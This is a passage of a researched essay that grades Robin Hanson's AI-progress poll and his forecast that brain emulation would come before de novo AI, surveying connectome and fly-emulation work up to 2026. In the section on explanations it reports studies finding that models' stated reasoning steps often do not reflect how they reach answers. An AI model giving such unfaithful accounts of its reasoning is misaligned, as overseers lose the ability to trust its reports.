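At the 2012 conference where Hanson began his poll, he was most impressed by a demonstration of a system that wrote sentences describing simple videos. Human judges rated 27% of its sentences as true and 8% as describing an important event in the video. Hanson thought this was good for such a hard problem.

The analogy experiments show how much has changed since then. Copycat could work on letter strings, but nobody could explain a new kind of puzzle to it in a sentence. Stevenson and colleagues gave language models almost the same instructions, in ordinary English, that they spoke to children. Beger's team asked models to state their rules in words, then sorted the replies as they sorted people's. Peter Norvig told Hanson in 2014 that deeper question answering still had far to go. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt, as Quanta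 Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts.

Models still misread some questions. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and concluded that they respond to how a problem looks rather than what it requires. None used its extended reasoning mode, so the result applies to quick answers.

These are real lapses in comprehension. But if language were only a third of the way to human level, as Cardie's pace implies, it should be easy to find everyday reading and writing tasks at which the best models are far worse than people. Christiano already found that difficult in 2022. Kautz's pace implies 15%, which is even harder to defend.

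### Robotic grasping

At the pace Aaron Dollar estimated, under 1% of the way to human ability in twenty years, robots would not match human hands until after the year 3990. Two tests from November 2026 give some idea of what robots can do now. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes a trial in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

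In a controlled test, the organizers decide in advance what the robot will handle and what counts as success. People can handle things that are wet, soft, tangled or half hidden, often without practice. A person who can pack car parts can also button a shirt and find a key at the bottom of a bag, but we cannot tell from the Mercedes-Benz trial whether the robot could do either. At a 96% success rate, a robot packing 1,000 parts a day would fail about 40 times. Simulations also leave out some of the difficulty, because they only approximate how real objects slip and bend.

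Factory robots could pick up known parts from known positions decades ago, so a high score on one production line is weak evidence of general dexterity. If Dollar's pace had continued, progress since 2014 would amount to about 0.6 of a percentage point. That seems too little, especially as Dollar had already noticed a speedup, but neither test measures the distance Dollar was estimating.

### Computer-assisted training

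Wendy Hall's answer for computer-assisted training was also under 1%. The natural standard is a good human teacher. A language model can answer a student's questions on almost any school subject at any hour, which no teaching program could do in 1993. But good answers don't guarantee that the student learns, which is the purpose of training.

Evidence on whether AI helps students learn is limited. In November 2026, Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* described a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

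To grade Hall's answer, a trial would need to assign similar students at random to a human tutor or an AI and test them later without either. A trial that compared students who had AI with students who had no extra help would not be enough, even if the result were clearly positive, because a program could help more than a worksheet and still be much worse than a human tutor.

### Explanations people can understand

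Thore Husfeldt gave the lowest figure in the poll, under 0.5%, for explanations that people can understand. "Explanation" here could mean either explaining a subject clearly, as a teacher does, or giving a true account of how the machine reached its answer.

Language models are good at the first. Webb and colleagues found that when GPT-4 solved letter puzzles correctly, it usually gave a coherent and accurate explanation. Beger and colleagues found that the grids models produced followed the models' stated rules in over 90% of the cases examined, including wrong answers.

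Even when a rule matches a model's answer, the model may not have used that rule to find it. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models do work better than earlier ones, but that the text they generate before answering does not necessarily reflect what is happening inside them. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of the written steps had little effect on leading open models' answers to mathematics questions. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall.

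Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the company's model reasons as a person would. Outsiders cannot easily check this, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw text of their models' reasoning. Older programs built from hand-written rules could list the rules they had applied, so machines may even have become worse in this second sense. Husfeldt gave a one-line answer without specifying which sense was meant.

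### Did the old fields include more than these tests?

Hanson could reply by applying his rule that fields should be judged by their old definitions. Hofstadter's larger aim was to understand how people notice, often without being asked, that one situation resembles another. On this view, machines have mastered the field's exercises, but most of its work is still to be done.

The reply works well for grasping and training, where the available tests cover a small part of what the experts were judging. It is weaker for analogy. Keeping the total at 8.5% would mean that the unsolved part makes up more than nine-tenths of the distance, and that all the progress from Copycat to a model that learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people is worth 3.5 points. Hanson's list also includes constraint satisfaction, a well-defined kind of problem, as already past human level, so a narrow achievement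 was enough in another case.

Fast progress in two subfields would not change Hanson's estimate much, because it depends on when half of all the subfields reach human level. But the same general-purpose language models produced most of the progress in both analogy and language, and people now also use them to control robots and teach students. If one method can advance several fields, the fields' past rates of progress are a poor guide to how long each will take.

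The table grades the assumption that each field would continue at its old pace, and does not grade the experts' estimates of the past.

| Field and expert | Share covered by end of 2026 at the old pace | Human level at that pace | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning (Mitchell) | 8.5% | 2392 | Early models failed on unfamiliar alphabets; by 2026 the best systems solved much harder puzzles and new games | Refuted |
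| Language (Cardie) | 33% | 2093 | Models follow ordinary instructions and answer hard questions, with some lapses in quick answers | Refuted |
| Language (Kautz) | 15% | 2196 | As above | Refuted |
| Robotic grasping (Dollar) | Under 1.6% | After 3990 | 96% success at one factory task; 61 of 100 attempts in simulation; no test of general dexterity | Not gradable, though probably too slow |
| Computer-assisted training (Hall) | Under 1.7% | After 3990 | AI can explain most school subjects, but its effect on learning is inconsistent | Not gradable |
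| Understandable explanation (Husfeldt) | Under 0.75% | After 5990 | Clear explanations of subjects; doubtful accounts of the models' own reasoning | Not gradable |
| Knowledge representation (Shanahan) | 17% | 2192 | Christiano could not tell what to measure | Not gradable |
| Early human vision (Meese) | 8% | 2394 | Unclear whether the answer was about machines or about the science of human sight | Not gradable |

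## Why did he expect brain emulation first?

Hanson expected people to be able to copy a brain long before they understood how it thinks. He thought engineers would need centuries to learn enough about thinking to design a mind. Copying one requires good enough scanners and computers and knowledge of how individual brain cells work, and he thought people could have all of these within a century or so.

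### Running old software on a new machine

Hanson made the argument in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), written in March 1994, soon after he left AI research. "Upload" was his word then for what he later called an em. He supposed that designing an intelligent system from scratch is among the hardest design tasks people face. In a footnote, he called this his impression from nine years in the field and added that many AI researchers disagreed.

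If AI is that hard, computers will probably match the brain's raw computing power before anyone can write a program that makes them think. By then neuroscientists may have learned how small parts of the brain, such as synapses and single cells, respond to signals from their neighbors, which is all the understanding an em requires. Hanson was confident that good enough models of these parts are possible, because physical influences are local and brains keep working through small disturbances. He acknowledged that the models might be hard to find.

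He compared this to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of computer. Suppose a company depends on a payroll program that runs only on an obsolete machine, and the person who wrote it has retired. Programmers could watch what the program does, guess how it works and write a new one. Or they could write an emulator, which makes a new computer behave like the old one, and run the payroll program unchanged. As Hanson told Horgan, an emulator works even if nobody understands the old program. De novo AI is like writing the new program, and an em is like the old program running on the emulator.

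Porting a brain would be harder than porting software. Hanson acknowledges in his essay that people who port software must at least understand its language. Engineers who emulate an old computer can look up its instructions in a manual, but neuroscientists have to discover by experiment what each type of cell does. They would also have to recover a person's memories from the fine structure and chemistry of brain tissue, whereas a technician can copy a program exactly from its disk.

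Horgan asked why engineers should be able to emulate brains when scientists cannot explain them. Hanson replied that explanation is a matter of degree. We only partly understand muscle, bone and skin, yet engineers have built working substitutes for many parts of the body. That is true, but most of those parts have a fairly simple job. An artificial hip has to bear weight and bend, while a brain emulation would have to preserve what the person had learned.

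### The three technical requirements

An emulation needs cheap and powerful computers, scans that show enough of a brain's structure and chemistry, and a model of how each type of cell processes signals. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson expected the computers and scans within a few decades if trends continued. He thought the cell models might take longer, but saw no reason the remaining types should be harder to model than those researchers had already modeled.

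The most detailed early study of these requirements came out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford that Hanson attended. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divided the work into scanning a brain, turning the scans into a model, and running the model. The second step includes tracing each fiber through a huge stack of images, finding the synapses, identifying the cell types, and estimating the strength of each connection.

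How hard brain emulation is depends on how much detail it needs. Someone who emulates a computer can reproduce its logical operations and ignore its electric currents. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that brains also have some level below which a simple summary can replace the details. Turbulent fluids have no such level, because small eddies keep affecting large ones. If brains have none either, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

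They described eleven possible levels, from broad mental functions down to quantum physics, and most people at the workshop expected the right one to be among the three in this table. The years are estimates of when $1 million would buy enough processing power to run one human brain at normal speed. The earlier year is based on how fast costs had fallen for supercomputers, and the later year on the slower trend for ordinary computers.

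| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Year affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | Neurons, their connections and when each one fires | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Also voltages, currents and ion channels within each cell | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of many chemicals | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |

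The electrophysiology figure assumes that the brain's cells are divided into about 10¹⁵ small compartments, each updated 10,000 times a second, with about 1,000 operations per update. These are rough guesses, but a tenfold error would move the date by only about four to six years. A project with $1 billion could afford the same computer 11 to 19 years sooner. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if the electrophysiology level is detailed enough.

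Hardware was the easiest part to forecast, because businesses and consumers pay for better computers whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain. Scanning was less certain. Workshop participants thought a scan would need to distinguish features about 5 nanometers across in slices 50 nanometers thick. Only electron microscopes seemed able to trace connections that finely, and they show little of a cell's chemistry. Nobody knew whether researchers could work out what a synapse does from its shape.

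A wiring diagram is not enough to run a brain emulation, because it does not show how strongly each cell responds to a signal. For example, biologists had mapped the connections among the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* by 1986, but in 2008 they still lacked detailed measurements of the neurons' electrical behavior.

Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article gave two examples of progress in modeling. Project Blue Brain had modeled about 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses from a rat's cortex, and a Stockholm team had seen realistic behavior in a simulation of 8 million neurons. But Sandberg and Bostrom noted that the large simulations of the time assigned neurons' properties at random within a preset range, without using scans of particular brains. These simulations showed that computers could handle many simulated neurons, but did not test whether anyone could copy a brain.

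In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) later simulated many futures under different assumptions about computing, scanning, neuroscience and funding. The model gave emulation a significant chance of arriving before 2064, if it is feasible.

### Why the forecast depends on slow AI

Hanson's forecast that emulation would come first also depended on his estimate that de novo AI would take centuries. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expected ems within roughly a century and judged that other AI would by then be less than halfway to human level. The second figure follows from his poll, since a field that covers another 5 to 10% of the distance every twenty years covers 25 to 50% in a century.

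By 2016, Hanson's forecast that emulation would come first depended more heavily on his forecast of slow AI than it had in 2008. In November 2008 he expected emulation in two to six decades, so it could have come first even if de novo AI took only seventy years. In 2016 he expected emulation in about a century, so de novo AI had to take longer than that for emulation to come first.

Alexander pointed out that de novo AI would come before brain emulation if it took less than fifty years, as AI researchers usually predicted. It would also come first if the speed of research doubled every twenty years, because the typical answer in Hanson's own poll would then imply a wait of 76 years.

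The rapid progress in language and analogy since the poll therefore weakens the forecast that emulation will come first. It does not refute the forecast, because cheaper computing helps both routes and progress on emulation could also have sped up. But Hanson can no longer assume that de novo AI is so far off that emulation has a century or more to arrive first.

Hanson also expected ems to speed up de novo AI. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he tied AI progress to economic growth and noted that three centuries at today's growth rate amount to about twenty doublings of the world economy. If ems made the economy double every month, as he thought possible, twenty doublings would take less than two years. His estimate of centuries for de novo AI therefore applies only to a world without ems.

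### How confident was he?

In a 1994 essay, Hanson called the upload scenario "rather likely". He was most definite in November 2008, when he welcomed Sandberg and Bostrom's study in a post on Overcoming Bias and called emulation the most likely route to AI. His views had not obviously changed by January 2011, when the blog post *The Singularity and economic history* reported that he considered emulation the most plausible near-term route.

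| Date | Hanson's words | Where |
|---|---|---|
| March 1994 | "as scenarios go, this one seems rather likely" | Essay by Hanson on uploads |
| June 2008 | "our best chance of achieving it within a century" | IEEE Spectrum |
| November 2008 | "the most likely route to artificial intelligence" | Overcoming Bias |
| November 2008 | "I guess emulation will come first" | Debate with Yudkowsky |
| 2016 | The next era is "likely to arise from" ems | Book by Hanson |
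| Probably 2021 or 2022 | "a bit more likely than LLM-based AI to be the first" | Answer by Hanson for Return |

Even in 2008 he was less sure than some of his published words suggest. He complained on Overcoming Bias that the opening of the IEEE Spectrum article was a bit too bold. In his last draft he had written only that a great break in economic history might come, but the printed version said he expected one.

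By the time of the book, he also defended emulation as a scenario worth studying even if it never happened. He told Horgan that any scenario with at least a 1% chance deserves its own book, and that this one qualified. In a passage Alexander quotes from the book, Hanson expected his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions held, and for at least 10% overall. The ratio suggests that he gave those assumptions a chance of about a third. This estimate is rough because both numbers are minimums and the assumptions include more than emulation arriving first.

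In *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, a George Mason University proposal he wrote in May 2015, Hanson also requested three years' funding to work out what would happen if human-level AI came instead from the steady accumulation of software.

Hanson's answer for Return is the latest statement in the table, though the online copy has no date. He mentions the image generator DALL-E, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, so he must have written it after that. He cites GPT-3 as the kind of text generator in the news and does not mention ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and which soon became much better known. So he probably wrote it in 2021 or 2022, although early 2023 is possible.

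In that answer, he compared emulation only with AI based on language models, so we cannot tell whether he still expected, as he had said in 2008, that emulation would reach human level before every other method. He did not give such figures, but suppose he thought emulation had a 35% chance of coming first, language models 30%, and all other kinds of AI 35%. Emulation would then be a bit more likely than language models, as he said, but less likely than de novo AI as a whole, at 65%.

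### Objections before language models

Alexander argued in his review of the book that the history of technology suggests the opposite. Engineers built cars without imitating muscle fibers, the first airplane did not flap its wings, and power stations do not copy the chemistry by which cells release energy. In each case people invented their own method before they understood the biological one.

He also thought Hanson underestimated how hard biology is to copy. By 2016, projects to simulate the roundworm had repeatedly disappointed their builders. OpenWorm, which Alexander considered the leading one, was reluctant to claim that its simulation much resembled a real worm. A $1.3 billion attempt to simulate a small part of a rat's brain had become a famous failure, partly for political reasons. Nobody knew how much small molecules or glia, the brain's other main type of cell, contributed to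 how the brain works. Meanwhile, AI programs could already beat chess grandmasters.

Hanson's reply, *Alexander on Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, was mostly about whether an em society would be a good one. He called the scenario's likelihood a side topic on which he claimed less expertise, and did not answer the comparison with cars and airplanes. One possible answer, from *The Singularity and economic history*, is that evolution has already done an enormous amount of work on the human brain, so engineers would do well to use the result. An airplane needs to do only a few of the things a bird does, whereas human-level AI has to match people at nearly all mental work.

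A more serious objection applies even if brain research succeeds. Researchers would learn a great deal about the brain before any emulation ran, and AI engineers could use that knowledge in the meantime. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems could advance AI without producing an emulation. The post presents this as a danger, but it is also a reason to expect de novo AI first.

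Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study supports parts of this objection. Like Hanson, they thought an emulation project needed little understanding of the whole brain, but they thought it could not succeed without some. Researchers need theories to decide which details to record and to judge whether a simulation is working. The study also listed AI as one use for partial results and as a technology that might overtake emulation.

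Researchers would emulate worms, insects and mice before people, which makes the problem worse. A mouse's brain has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human's, so by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates computers could run a mouse emulation 11 to 19 years before a human one. If scanning and cell models kept pace, AI engineers would have more than a decade to experiment on the emulated mouse brain, changing one part at a time and rerunning it from the same starting point.

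Hanson thought people would find little they could use in the brain's design. In a mailing list exchange titled *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) asked readers to imagine dozens of tangled financial programs from decades ago, available only as machine code. He argued that it would be very hard to extract a general design for a financial system from them, and he considered the brain a similar tangle. Rafal Smigrodzki, another list member, answered that ems would not be much like today's software and that such analogies are tricky. Hanson relied on the same idea in *The Age of Em*, where he assumed that even people who could run ems would be unable to reorganize them beyond a limited set of tweaks.

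His comparison is a good reason to doubt that anyone could extract a complete design from the brain, but AI engineers might need only a few ideas from it. They had already used one in artificial neural networks, the basis of deep learning, which began as networks of greatly simplified neurons and can learn without reproducing any real brain.

Hanson and his critics differ mainly over what intelligence consists of. If a few general learning methods account for most of it, researchers with a working emulation of a mouse brain would have a good chance of finding them before anyone finished emulating a human brain. Hanson thought intelligence depends on thousands of specialized mechanisms, in which case finding a tenth of them might help very little, and copying a whole brain could be quicker. In a talk transcribed as Hopenglish's *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers*, he said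 he doubted that anyone would discover a grand theory of intelligence that greatly sped up AI. Reviewing the book on the blog Bayesian Investor, McCluskey identified the assumption that intelligence is so hard to understand as one of the most uncertain in the scenario.

Hanson's 2015 proposal raises another difficulty for his forecast, though he did not present it as one. He wrote that partial emulations would have far less economic value than AI software that falls short of human level. A program that only translates documents can earn money, while an emulation that reproduces nine-tenths of a person may be unable to do any job. Companies therefore have a reason to pay for each step toward de novo AI, but much of the work toward emulation depends on research grants until it is nearly finished. Hanson expected diminishing returns to research money, which would reduce this advantage of de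 novo AI but not remove it.

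## How close is brain emulation now, and is the order settled?

Nobody has emulated any animal's brain, not even that of the roundworm, which has about 300 neurons. Of the three requirements Hanson listed in 2008, researchers have made the most progress on computing power and scanning. They still cannot model brain cells well enough, the requirement he thought might take longest. Neither brain emulation nor de novo AI has reached human level, so the order is not settled, but de novo AI is much closer.

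*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The report distinguishes emulation, which produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, from simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might copy their style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

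| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Whole nervous system, 1986 | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, but checking unfinished in 2025 | About 80% of the brain, too slowly to catch single signals |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, 2024 | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimeter, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
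| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimeter, about a millionth of the brain, mostly unchecked | Tiny samples from hospital patients |

### Why a connectome is not an emulation

A connectome shows which neurons connect and at how many points, but not what each connection does. Suppose neuron A has ten synapses onto neuron B, and B fires when it receives at least 8 units of current. The connectome is the same whether each synapse passes 1 unit or half a unit, but at 1 unit B fires whenever A does, and at half a unit A alone never makes B fire.

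Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) lists other things missing from a table of connections, including the delay at each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Some chemical signals also bypass synapses. In one worm experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers switched on neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those predicted from the wiring.

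A connectome also records a single moment, because researchers have to slice up the brain to make it. It does not show the rules by which connections strengthen or weaken with experience, and an emulated person without those rules could not learn a new job.

Researchers can use recordings from living brains to estimate the missing values, and then test the finished model on recordings they held back. But they often can't tell from recordings alone whether two neurons that fire together are connected or a third is driving both. To find out, they have to switch one of the two on or off and see what happens to the other.

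Recording the activity of a whole brain is already difficult in small animals and far harder in mammals. In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that fully recording a mouse brain would take 14 billion measurements a second, or 200 per neuron. The best optical methods can record a million neurons about 20 times a second, which is 1/700 of that rate. A human brain would need about 860,000 times as many measurements a second as these methods can make.

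Schons expects that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain infeasible for the near future. Researchers would instead have to study small animals to learn rules that predict a neuron's behavior from its shape and molecules, then apply those rules to scans of larger brains. Schons calls this approach speculative. One team has collected the kind of data it needs by recording about 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva and then scanning the same animal's brain. That project had cost more than $10 million since 2019.

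### The roundworm

The 1986 map of the roundworm took about fifteen years and combined parts of several animals. Attempts to simulate the worm from this map have produced a few behaviors. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, models the worm's neurons, muscles and body, and its developers compare the results with the movements and neural activity of real worms. The simulated worm can crawl, but researchers had measured only a few of the relevant ion channels, the pores that control a cell's electrical activity, so the developers estimated others from data on different species. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed, signals ran only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm could not react to its surroundings.

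BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, added that feedback. It covers 136 neurons and 96 muscles, and its simulated worm zigzags toward a chemical as real worms do. Its builders checked five neurons against direct electrical measurements. They also adjusted the synapses so that the whole network's activity closely matched recordings, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The model leaves out more than half the worm's neurons, and no worm model yet includes neuropeptides, chemical messengers the worm uses heavily.

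Critics of brain emulation often ask why anyone should expect a human emulation when researchers have had a map of a worm's nervous system for forty years and still haven't emulated the worm. Schons answers that the worm is unusually hard to record. Its head swings nearly twice its own width every second and its body twists into loops, so researchers lose track of which neuron is which. That helps explain the delay, but it offers little reassurance about human emulation, since recording every neuron in a human brain would be much harder still.

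### The fruit fly and the "upload" of 2026

The best results in brain emulation so far have come from the fruit fly. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and correcting its errors took about 33 person-years.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model with very few assumptions. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant. They chose the constant so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons would strongly activate a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. Then they stimulated other taste and touch neurons in the model and compared the results with recordings from real flies and experiments that switched neurons on or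 off. The model was right on 91% of 164 predictions.

That is strong evidence that wiring determines much of what these circuits do. But the tests mainly covered feeding and antenna cleaning. The model could not learn, and its neurons stayed silent unless stimulated.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues instead filled in the missing values by training. They built a model of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system, with its wiring fixed to match the real fly's, and trained it to detect motion in film clips. The model's neurons came to respond to light, dark and direction much as biologists had found in living flies.

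In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked toward food, stopped to clean itself and ate. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more modest result, in which Eon connected Shiu's brain model to a virtual body that another group had built. Every 15 milliseconds the software passed sensory signals to the brain model, read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and turned it into commands such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The visual activity shown in the video had little effect on what the fly did, and the account includes no test of the complete system against living flies.

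*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a detailed critique, argues that a short script telling the fly to groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk could have produced much the same video. The demonstration therefore cannot show whether the brain model was doing anything flylike. Eon's engineers did useful work joining the parts, but most of the evidence about the brain still comes from Shiu's original tests.

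Hanson is an adviser to Eon. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), he reposted a comment by Kenneth Hayworth, another adviser, who had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. The repost suggests Hanson did not accept the claim either.

A newer map removes one of Eon's obstacles. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* maps the brain and nerve cord of a single male fly, about 166,000 neurons. FlyWire had not included the nerve cord, which resembles our spinal cord and turns the brain's commands into movement. After the map appeared in the journal Cell in September 2026, hobbyists posted videos of fly brains playing computer games. Mineault looked for the code and found that most of the demonstrations did not run the full path from sensation to movement. The creator of one said it had learned a single music track and could not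 play others.

Janelia researchers presented a more careful model in November 2026, according to *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026). They linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that control it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern similar to that in living flies. Activating the same neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn. This is a better test than Eon's because it compares neural activity in the model with neural activity in the animal, though only for walking.

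### Mice and people

A mouse has about 500 times as many brain neurons as a fly. The largest detailed map covers a cubic millimeter of one mouse's visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers published it in April 2025 together with recordings from the same tissue, but had fully checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Princeton University (2025) reported that the researchers had also used the data to build "digital twins", models that scientists can use to predict results before testing them in a laboratory. A digital twin can predict activity well without reproducing its causes, so it is not necessarily an emulation.

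Money is the main obstacle to mapping a whole mouse brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million, that having people correct the traced neurons would cost $7–21 billion, and that the work would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks it could take about five years and cost $100 million, though the same essay elsewhere puts a first map in the low hundreds of millions. These estimates are lower mainly because PATHFINDER, a Google program, cuts human checking about 80-fold. If that saving held for a whole brain, Wellcome's estimate for checking would fall to roughly $90–260 million.

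The US government's BRAIN CONNECTS program aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to be ready to map a whole one by 2033. Funding for this kind of work is not fully secure. The Transmitter reported that several mouse connectome teams lost federal grants in 2025 when the government cut Harvard's funding, although Harvard promised $250 million of its own money for affected research.

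Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to brain emulation. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. But it tested the computer much more than it tested brain emulation, because the team guessed the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses.

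Schons estimates that the simplest kind of human brain model would need about 20,000 GPUs, which would spend most of their time moving data. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that $1 million could buy the hardware for such a model in 2019 at the earliest. That was too early, since $1 million would allow only $50 for each of the 20,000 GPUs.

### When might a human emulation arrive?

| Forecast | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
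|---|---|---|---|
| Schons, 2026 | Fly or fish larva: 2029–2034 | 2030s, for about $1 billion | Late 2040s, for tens of billions |
| Survey of neuroscientists | Worm: 2045 | 2065 | 2125 |
| Metaculus forecasters, October 2025 | – | – | November 2073 |

Schons describes these budgets and dates as optimistic. The human date assumes that emulations of smaller brains succeed first, and Schons says it could slip by another 20 to 50 years. The survey, *What are memories made of?*, asked neuroscientists when someone would first emulate a member of each species. For a human, the median participant gave a 10% chance by 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200. The third forecast comes from *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), a question with 173 participants on the public forecasting site Metaculus.

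The neuroscientists don't expect a worm emulation until 2045, more than a decade after Schons expects a fly emulation. Part of the gap may come from the lack of an agreed standard for what counts as an emulation. After Eon's announcement, Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, called for definitions and tests that researchers could apply to such claims.

In 2008, Hanson guessed that emulation would arrive between 2028 and 2068, and the early end of that range is no longer achievable. Schons's date for human emulation falls inside the range, the Metaculus median falls five years after it, and the neuroscientists' median falls more than half a century after it. The forecast can't be settled yet, but emulation will probably arrive later than he guessed.

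### What would settle the order?

De novo AI and brain emulation should have to pass the same test of human-level ability, including projects that last for months and jobs that require learning along the way. Neither high exam scores from de novo AI nor a few minutes of realistic brain activity from an emulation would be enough. The test should also consider speed, because at the pace of the Fudan simulation, an emulated accountant would need four months to do one day's work.

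An emulation must also get its abilities from a scanned brain. A good test would be to ask it about things the original person knew but had never written down or told the builders. Schons expects the first human emulations to fail this test, because researchers will probably combine data from many brains into a generic emulation. That would not be an em in Hanson's sense. But if it reached human level before any other AI, it would be fair to say emulation came first, since its builders would have copied brains without having to design a mind. An AI that only borrowed a learning method from neuroscience would count as de novo.

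The Metaculus question *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, which mentions Hanson's book, uses similar criteria. In October 2025 its 434 forecasters put the chance that emulation would come first at 1%. That is probably a little lower than the overall chance that Hanson is right, because the question is void if neither route succeeds by 2060, which excludes a future in which AI stalls and emulation comes first in 2080. In a comment on the prediction market *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, the forecaster Daniel Eth gave emulation about a 3% chance of coming first at any date, and said that most of this came from futures in which progress is slow.

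AI appears much closer to its goal than emulation does, which supports these low odds. AI systems already do much skilled mental work, and the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that beat people at every task. The best fly models reproduce a handful of behaviors, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Even if emulation arrived on Schons's optimistic date, it would come first only if AI took at least as long as those researchers expected. The order is not yet settled, but Hanson's forecast of it is very likely to turn out wrong.

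### How emulation could still come first

Emulation could still come first if governments halted AI development for long enough. If emulation arrived at the Metaculus median date of 2073, the halt would have to start before AI reached human level and last until then. It might have to last longer, because a strict ban could also slow emulation researchers, who rely on AI to trace neurons and would need large computing centers to run a human brain. The ban could also cover emulations directly.

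AI could also speed up neuroscience, but emulation would then come first only if AI became good enough to transform brain research and still couldn't do most other mental work for years afterward. For example, if AI tools brought the first human emulation forward from 2073 to 2045, but the same line of AI reached human level in 2035, emulation would still come second.

Schons doubts that AI will shorten the whole process dramatically, because researchers still have to prepare tissue, run microscopes and experiment on living animals. Other forecasters seem to agree. In Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, 49 of them gave a 1.5% chance that anyone would have uploaded a human mind within five years after human-level AI arrived.

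A third possibility is that emulating a brain requires much less detail than most researchers think. Shiu's results are encouraging because a model with identical neurons and a single adjustable constant predicted so much. But Mineault points out that wiring drives most of what a fly's brain does, while learning has a larger role in the mammalian cortex, so a model this simple may not work for people. Even if it did, someone would still have to map a human brain, and Schons estimates that the first map would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices.

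## What did he bet on in 2014, and who won?

In December 2014 Hanson offered four bets, each on a US statistic that he expected to jump by 2025 if computers were about to take over a large share of jobs. He won the two bets that people are known to have accepted, and would almost certainly have won the others. The wins are evidence against the prediction of mass job losses by 2025, but much weaker evidence that human-level AI is a century away, because many people who expected it by mid-century would have declined the bets.

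### Why he looked at hardware

In late 2014 many people were warning that automation was about to destroy jobs on a new scale. Hanson replied that people had given such warnings every few decades for centuries. He also quoted Elon Musk, who had recently said there was a risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most.

Hanson reasoned that if new software could do many more jobs, employers would spend less on salaries and more on software and the computers to run it. If this were happening across the economy, computer hardware's share of the economy should be growing. In the official figures he quoted, that share fell from 2.3% in 1997 to 1.7% in 2003 and 1.56% in 2012.

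He would rather have bet on software itself, and on figures for the whole world, but he found such statistics hard to come by.

### The four offers

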